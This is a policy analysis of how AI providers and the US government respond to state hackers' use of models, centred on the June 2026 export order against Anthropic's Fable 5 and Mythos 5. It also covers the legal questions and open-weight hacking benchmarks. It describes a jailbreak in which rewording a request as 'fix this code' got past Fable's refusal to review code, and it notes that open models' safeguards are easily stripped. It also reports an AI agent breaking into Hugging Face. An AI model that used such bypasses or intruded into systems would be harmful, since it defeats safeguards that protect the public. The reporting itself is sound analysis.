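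OpenAI's design keeps more power with the provider, since OpenAI can act on the signal. But a signal such as "serious, hacking" doesn't identify the victim or show which government may be responsible. OpenAI can close the account, but it can't warn anyone unless the customer chooses to share the text.

### What no single company can see

Attackers can spread an operation over several companies' models, so the companies need each other's information, and they already use some of it. Anthropic found a political propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. A tip from the investigative group All Eyes On Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

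The main formal channel for sharing information between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members share information about threats and about flaws such as jailbreaks, and the Forum has helped companies alert their counterparts when OpenAI or Anthropic published a report.

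Only Frontier Model Forum members take part in its information sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers, according to its *Progress Update*, but for now xAI and the Chinese companies whose models many hackers could use are outside it. Members also decide for themselves what to tell governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer rules and protections for companies that share information, which suggests that some hold back for fear of legal consequences.

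Security firms see a different part of an operation, the malware that turns up on victims' machines. They usually link attacks to one group by comparing code, a method that AI is making less reliable. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware and had seven families of remote-access tools. A firm that found two of these families on different networks could easily attribute them to two groups. If the group used a hosted model, the provider might have seen a single account asking for all seven.

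## Is using a hosted model an export? The US order of June 2026

A provider that screens and monitors its customers decides who may use its models. In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decision about two of its models by demanding an export licence before any foreigner could use them. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. They withdrew the demand after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

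### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, including engineers on work visas in Anthropic's offices.

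Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running, as Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
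| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a Commerce Department list |
| From 1 July | The general public | The listed organisations, with talks about adding other partners |

Lutnick ended the requirement in a second and third letter, on 26 and 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce still claimed the power to restrict the models, and reserved the right to bring the licences back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

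### What the Amazon researchers found

Both sides agree that the dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials heard about it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the discovery was.

The government has not published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of its case, which comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. On this account, the order was a reluctant last resort. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick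 justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic did not say in the statement whether officials had asked it to fix or withdraw Fable beforehand.

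Katie Moussouris of Luta Security had read the research paper, which Anthropic had sent her privately for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, plus new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

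Anthropic later gave a slightly less innocent description, writing on 30 June that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may well refer to the same kind of script, since the surest way to test a repair is to try the attack again. Every other model that Anthropic tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also found the same flaws as Fable.

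This is good evidence that the researchers had not produced a cyber weapon. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because the researchers used known and planted flaws, and a less capable model's success shows only that those flaws were easy to find. Fable had the abilities of Mythos underneath its safeguards, so if rewording a request got past the block on reviewing code, the same trick might have helped someone find a serious unknown flaw. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check this without the paper or a test on harder targets.

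Officials therefore had a reason to want a quick answer. They could have got one within days, without harming defenders, by having government testers try the technique on difficult code. When the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards, it agreed that both the original and the improved versions were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

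### The powers Commerce cited

Mayer Brown sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The first is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS makes its rules. Subsection (b)(1) lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Congress attached a procedure to this power. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), several members of Congress asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had consulted other agencies and notified the public before it identified the models as a controlled technology. Commerce seems to have had little opportunity to notify the public, since it wrote to Anthropic privately, three days after the models came out.

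The second provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The risk was real, since Chinese and Russian state hackers had already used Claude. But BIS had never used the provision to require licences for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

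Unless Anthropic could verify every user, a ban on all foreigners would work no better than a ban on Chinese users. Commerce could reasonably argue that a country limit is useless for a hosted model because users can hide where they are, but a user in Shanghai could pretend to be an American in Ohio too. The argument also doesn't explain the ban on Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose identities the company already knew.

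### Whether a model is a controlled item

Both provisions apply only if the export regulations cover the model. To count as technology, Claude had to be information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. If Commerce meant to control the models themselves, it was going beyond its earlier controls, which covered only weights and source code, according to Mayer Brown.

The government has a stronger case for controlling the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, under entry 4E091. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Just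 Security contrasts that position with the broad order the same administration sent Anthropic a year later.

BIS formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Model weights can still be controlled, because the military-intelligence provision also applies to items not on the list.

But a control on weights would not have justified the June order. Anthropic never sends its customers the weights, so such a control would have applied only to foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that those employees may include people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

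Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt as widely available software. This defence looks weak if the controlled item is the weights, which the public cannot download. It looks stronger under the government's theory that using Fable amounts to receiving it, since Anthropic would then have already released it to anyone with a credit card. Even then, Commerce could argue that Fable was not available to everyone because Anthropic refused to sell in China, Russia and Iran.

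### Whether remote use is an export

BIS had answered a very similar question in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2009 opinion concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export rules. The law firm Wiley summarises the general position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026): a company that keeps software on an American server exports nothing when foreigners use it from abroad, as long as they cannot download the program and do not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable customer does not receive the program, its code or a licence key, and only some answers could contain controlled technology.

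Cloud companies had relied on these advisory opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in late June. An agency can change its position, and an advisory opinion covers only the question asked. But Commerce departed from the opinions in a private letter to one company, which left every other provider unsure whether they still applied.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, for whom Commerce needed the deemed export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that the foreigner has to learn something about the technology itself, so a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but learns nothing about its weights or design.

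*Harvard Law Review* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that machines can run but people can barely read. The deemed export rule excludes object code, although a patient engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source.

Commerce's best reply is that Chinese laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself reported about 190 million such exchanges in 2026, so the risk is more than theoretical. But a laboratory that distils Claude ends up with its own model and its own weights, and doesn't learn how Claude works. Distillation also requires answers in bulk, so it might justify a limit on very heavy users, but it gives no reason to stop a Canadian programmer from asking one question.

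This was the weakest part of the order. If using a model is neither an export nor a release, Commerce had no power over Fable's customers at home or abroad, however dangerous the jailbreak was.

### Whether a single answer could be controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a theory under which the government would not have to show that Anthropic had released the model. Suppose a user abroad asks a model how to write a program that evades antivirus software, and the model replies with a method that works. The control list already includes technology for developing intrusion software, and information needed to write such a program could fit that description. The user has plainly received that information, whether or not the model itself was released.

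The theory is plausible, but it would support a much narrower rule than the June order. Most answers contain no controlled technology, and even an answer about an exploit may fall under the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure or only repeat published information. Under License Exception ACE, a private customer in Germany could usually receive the remaining answers without a licence, but a customer in China usually could not. Rozenshtein himself thinks a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Whether they were too weak depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

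*Harvard Law Review* objects that Lutnick named the two models in his letter but not their answers or any controlled item those answers would help someone build. Access to answers that a model has not yet written is also, at most, potential.

The theory that a dangerous answer is an export would apply to any company's model, and to answers given before 12 June. OpenAI and Google would then need licences for some of their models' answers to Chinese users, which nobody in the government has suggested.

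Commerce could not easily have used the Treasury's sanctions powers instead. Some of the Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover cloud services, but they are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials". A model's answers might count as such materials. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The open letter

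Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the order, under the slogan "Free Fable". They argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also noted that Commerce had taken no action against OpenAI's comparable Daybreak service, and that Fable's safeguards were so sensitive that security workers joked about them on launch day.

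The AI Village, which has organised public events for testing AI safeguards, helped draft the letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) argues that determined attackers can get past the safeguards of any language model. Every advanced model would fail a standard of perfect resistance, so nobody could apply one consistently.

The claim that Fable was not unique weakens part of the signatories' case. If other models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. The signatories' case is stronger when they describe Fable as a coding model. Its safeguards already blocked much security work, so defenders mostly lost help with the programming needed to repair and test software. The AI Village considered the two models among the most powerful available for that work.

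Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to exclude the company. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on AI exports, said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Commerce did not restrict similar models, which is consistent with a political motive but also with a hurried response to a warning that happened to be about Fable.

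Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also written that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, as long as there were protections against arbitrary decisions. The June order came with no published test results and no obvious way for Anthropic to appeal.

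### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "existential" because it could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

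Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question, so Commerce could send the same kind of letter again, and the company receiving it would have no precedent to rely on.

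### The bills in Congress and the November chip rule

Congress could settle the question by changing the law. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. It was still pending at the end of June and does not appear to have become law since.

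Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on remote access without waiting for Congress, but its rule covers only chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad that American rules did not let them buy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will rent out a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS says that such computing power could support cyber-espionage, among other dangers.

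The rule avoids the legal weakness of the June order because BIS still treats the shipment of the chips as the export, and the renting only determines whether the shipment needs a licence. In Wiley's reading, BIS has narrowed its old position on remote access without fully abandoning it. The rule does little about hackers, because a group using a hosted model through an ordinary account would fall far below the threshold.

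As of December 2026, the three advisory opinions therefore still describe the general position on hosted software. The June letters were the only exception for an AI model, and Commerce has withdrawn them.

### How new models reach the public

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government before they release powerful models, and a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws.

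The June dispute quickly gave the voluntary process more force. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Officials had requested this limit (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called it a short-term step while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable process for future releases.

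Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also offered the government's testers computing power for their research and staff to work beside them.

The government did not need a licence requirement to get these promises, but companies now know what might happen if they refuse. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable alternative. BIS could decide which technical abilities worry it and put models that have them in a temporary category on the public control list. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance. Commerce does not appear to have done this by December, so the arrangement still depends on agreements with individual companies.

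### The effect on state hackers

There is no public evidence that the order stopped a state hacking operation. The hacking cases in Anthropic's September report all involved its weaker models, which stayed available throughout the shutdown. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude ran from May to July, so the shutdown did not end it.

A hacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, the last of which Commerce has no authority over. The order might have delayed some group that Anthropic never detected, but only by 18 days.

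The June 2026 order showed how quickly a government can remove a hosted model. Commerce did it with one letter in a few hours. Israel has threatened to shut down spyware systems whose buyers misuse them, but it would have to act against each customer, and nobody can recall model weights after publication. Commerce's speed would be valuable if state hackers were already using a universal jailbreak. Sacks described a less urgent case, in which a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards.

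The more durable results came from the negotiations. Anthropic trained the stricter July classifier and promised to report malicious use to the government. Those reports may help officials identify state hackers sooner. But Anthropic had been working with the government on safety for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to much of this without being shut down first.

### The cost to defenders

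Commerce sent the order on a Friday evening with immediate effect, so defenders lost both models with no time to finish work or move it elsewhere. Many volunteers who maintain open-source software are not American, and the AI Village stressed that such developers rely on coding agents because attackers now exploit newly reported flaws so quickly.

Nobody has measured the damage the order did. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, so a complete two-week stop might have delayed around 2,500 discoveries. The real figure was probably much lower, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, the model those partners had been using. Partners also need time to repair the flaws they find, and they could have kept doing so during a stop.

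The order also affected allied governments. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, which interrupted the work of one of the few outside bodies able to check the safeguards that worried Washington. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access stunted allies' cyber capabilities more generally.

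### The release to named partners

Lutnick's letter of 26 June contained a much narrower control. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he attached a list of the partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The list included major American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use the model without a licence. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that the other restrictions stayed in force and that Lutnick kept the right to adjust them.

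Commerce now judged users by whether it trusted their employer, rather than by their nationality. A French engineer at an American power company was acceptable because the company was on the list. Anthropic no longer had to find out each user's nationality, because employers already know who their staff are.

Commerce could have exempted existing American partners in its first letter, on 12 June. Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, and Anthropic had already picked the organisations that could use it. The exemption would have spared those partners two weeks without the model at little extra risk, since the jailbreak that alarmed officials bypassed the safeguards on Fable.

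The partial release also brought back the less restricted model first. Mythos 5 will do hacking work that Fable refuses, but its users were known organisations, while anyone could use Fable. Commerce evidently trusted screened customers more than classifiers. That is reasonable for a model with a few hundred users, although the Discord group that got into Mythos Preview through a contractor had shown that outsiders can still get access.

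The list left out Glasswing's foreign partners, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore their access. A list of American organisations protects American networks first, but attackers often reach those networks through software maintained abroad.

A list of approved users also could not have replaced the order on Fable, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. No department could approve that many people by name, and few of them would wait for approval. For a model on general sale, a narrower control has to limit what the model will do for an unknown user. In practice, that means the classifiers that Commerce decided not to trust on 12 June and accepted, in a stricter form, on 30 June.

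## Do the rules matter when states can use open models or build their own?

The day after Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and resell it. According to Lawfare, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) marketed the model by promising borderless access. The timing was probably a coincidence, because such a release takes more than a day to prepare. An engineer in Canada who lost access to Anthropic's Fable on Friday could download a weaker replacement on Saturday that American officials could not switch off, and so could a hacking unit in any country.

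### How published models escape the controls

Customer screening, usage monitoring and the June order all worked through the provider's servers. When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer has no account to screen and no log to read, and the user can leave out the classifiers.

That leaves the refusals the developer trained into the model, which anyone who hosts it can get round, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Users of recent Chinese models may not need to get round refusals at all. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks.

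Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so the comparison with Claude should be read with some caution. The GLM-5.3 finding is consistent with what the government testers saw in earlier Chinese models.

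### The exemption for published software

Publishing a model also takes it outside American export rules. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts widely distributed software, according to the Harvard Law Review. Material qualifies if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, so a free download from a website normally counts. The exemption also protects scientific papers and open-source programs, and without it a professor might need a licence to publish an article.

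The Biden administration kept this principle when it put model weights on the control list in 2025. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule excluded all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a strong closed model to one customer in India, but not to post an equally strong model for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open development outside the controls. The result is odd, but it arises because licensing officials judge particular recipients, and a public download has no particular recipient.

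Congress could instead require companies to get permission before publishing weights. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But source code, unlike weights, is written partly for people to read.

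Requiring a US licence to publish open models would also miss most of the strongest ones, because Chinese companies make them and only the Chinese government could stop their release. In summer 2026, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and AI companies campaigned against the restrictions, according to Tech Policy Press. A ban might keep those models out of American companies, but it would not stop a hacker in Tehran from using one they had already downloaded.

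### How far open models trail

Open models help a state less if they are much weaker than the ones that providers still control. AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is one of several. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated a gap of about eight months, but that figure covers abilities in general. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3.

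The newest measurement is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

| Evaluator | Open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
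| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | 4 to 5 months, going by release dates |

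The gap between open and closed models narrowed from 2025 to mid-2026 and has since held roughly steady. It is hard to be more exact because evaluators match each open model to the closed model it most resembles, and closed models improve in jumps, so estimates can shift by a month or two depending on the test.

Even with a steady gap, open models are getting more dangerous. Commerce decided in June that no foreigner should use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic still gives it only to organisations it has checked. About five months later, slightly sooner than Anthropic had predicted, anyone could download a model that attacked AISI's networks as well as Mythos 5 did.

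Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that one of the networks had antivirus software running on every machine and its weaker login methods switched off. Kimi succeeded there three times in ten, at about $42 for each successful run. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the test but used Kimi as Moonshot sells it, and Kimi didn't refuse anything.

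Moonshot had tried to make the model safer before publishing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how it measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. This is better than teaching a model to refuse, because users can't unlock a skill the model doesn't have. But the AISI result suggests that this approach doesn't do much against network attacks, which depend more on patience and stolen passwords than on new exploits.

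The strongest closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, but AISI had already seen OpenAI's best models solve it. The Decoder describes a CAISI chart showing that Chinese models have improved at hacking since early 2025 but have stayed behind American ones throughout.

Open models were furthest behind at writing exploits, as Kimi K3's browser tests showed in July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) called the gap real but narrowing, and reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. An experiment with GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, suggests that open models have improved a lot since then. The model could attack Firefox users through flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its code.

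Open models may do some defensive work as well as closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a threat-detection benchmark. Given enough turns to finish, the two best open models matched or outscored the two strongest closed ones, and one of the open models cost less than a tenth as much.

Defenders also turn to open models when closed ones refuse to help. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, the company wanted Claude Opus to help investigate. Claude's safeguards blocked this, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Governments that want to restrict open models would have to consider that defenders could lose this option.

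### Adapting an open model

These tests mostly use models as the developers released them, but a hacking unit can improve its copy. *CyberFactory* (2026) further trained the open model Qwen 3.5 on examples of security work. The share of tasks it solved on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. The retrained model scored 14.8 points higher than GLM-5.2 and 6.4 points higher than Kimi K2.7, both larger models. The original Qwen 3.5 had the same tools and the same hour per task, so the extra training explains the gain.

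The software around the model also matters. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that an AI system without the restricted frontier model found all nine test flaws with the researchers' help and none when it worked alone. That help took months of design and considerable expertise. The paper acknowledges that this can be read as an argument for restrictions, because a typical attacker lacks that time and expertise. A state hacking unit may well have both, so restrictions on the best models probably delay amateurs longer than they delay intelligence services.

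Building a model from scratch is much harder than using an open one. Of the four countries that appear most often in the AI companies' reports, only China has laboratories close to the frontier. Russia, Iran and North Korea can adapt Chinese models, which gives them most of the benefit at a small part of the cost.

### What attackers choose

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models, or with hosted access from illegal resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose November report covers Gemini and other companies' tools, found that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompting to autonomous frameworks that run several agents. These frameworks usually let the operator choose the model, so if a provider closes the operator's account, the operator can switch to a different model by changing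 a setting.

Nobody has published a figure for how often state hackers use open models. Security firms see the damage on victims' machines, which may not show what model wrote the commands. The best-documented cases involve hosted models, but those are the only cases a provider can document. GTG-20006, the Russian group that spied on Ukraine, used Claude when open models were available, so it presumably thought the better model was worth the risk of discovery. The consultant in Mali designed his interception system with Claude but built it to run on local models, which gave him the better model's help with the design and a lower risk of discovery when the system was running.

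Price doesn't favour hosted models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and a group that runs its own copy also pays for hardware and maintenance staff. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that a cheap model can raise the total cost if it produces more false leads for people to check. The extra checking matters to a small criminal group, but an intelligence service already has people to do it.

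Secrecy is probably the better reason for a state to use an open model. A Russian unit that uses Claude or a hosted Chinese model reveals its targets to Anthropic or the Chinese company. It can keep them to itself by running its own copy of an open model.

### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places where something that many people need passes through a few hands. Khawam starts from the fact that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. An export control therefore has to affect something a developer needs before publication or something a user still needs afterwards.

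The published weights fail that test, and so do the hacking programs and agent frameworks that anyone can download. Access to the strongest closed models passes it in principle, because Chinese developers have used the answers of American models to improve their own, but Anthropic's customer checks did little to keep those developers out. Advanced chips pass it best because very few companies can make them, they are hard to copy, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model.

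### The November rule on computing power

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is meant to control access to those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that it should stop companies from using third countries to avoid the existing restrictions.

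The rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. BIS measures computing power by "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles, and the threshold is 12 million. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because the rule counts data centres that share resources as a single system. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

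The rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to screen their customers, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This goes further than Anthropic's ownership rule, which applies only above 50%. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't require a licence for computing used in commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, because it thinks this computing poses less of a threat. All advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because buyers might pass them on, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. BIS will judge applications from data centres with Chinese customers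 case by case, so the rule doesn't amount to a ban.

### Whether the rule touches a hacking unit

In the rule, BIS refers to running models as well as training them, but a rough calculation suggests the threshold is much too high to affect hackers who only run a model.

Maier says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 35 chips, and a working system might need about 50. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 16,000, so 50 of them total 800,000, or about 7% of the threshold. A unit could rent enough chips to run 15 copies of the model before reaching the threshold, and each copy can serve many agents at once.

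*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that most people can only run small open models because they lack the hardware for large ones. That is true of a student in Changsha, but a government ministry can buy or rent 50 chips. A Chinese ministry could use domestic chips or the many American ones already in the country.

The rule might still catch a hacking unit by accident. The threshold appears to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so a centre that serves a large Chinese company would need a licence and would have to look into its other customers. A unit could avoid this by renting from a smaller centre.

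The rule is more likely to affect training. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for about two months to train its V3 model in 2024. That is nearly three times the threshold, although a developer just below it could have done the same work in about five months. Recent models are much larger, so the limit would constrain their developers more. The rule could therefore slow the development of the next open models without affecting anyone who uses the current ones. It has been in force for only a few weeks, so there is no evidence yet of any effect, and Chinese developers may make up some of the difference by distilling American models.

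### Whether a few months' lead helps defenders

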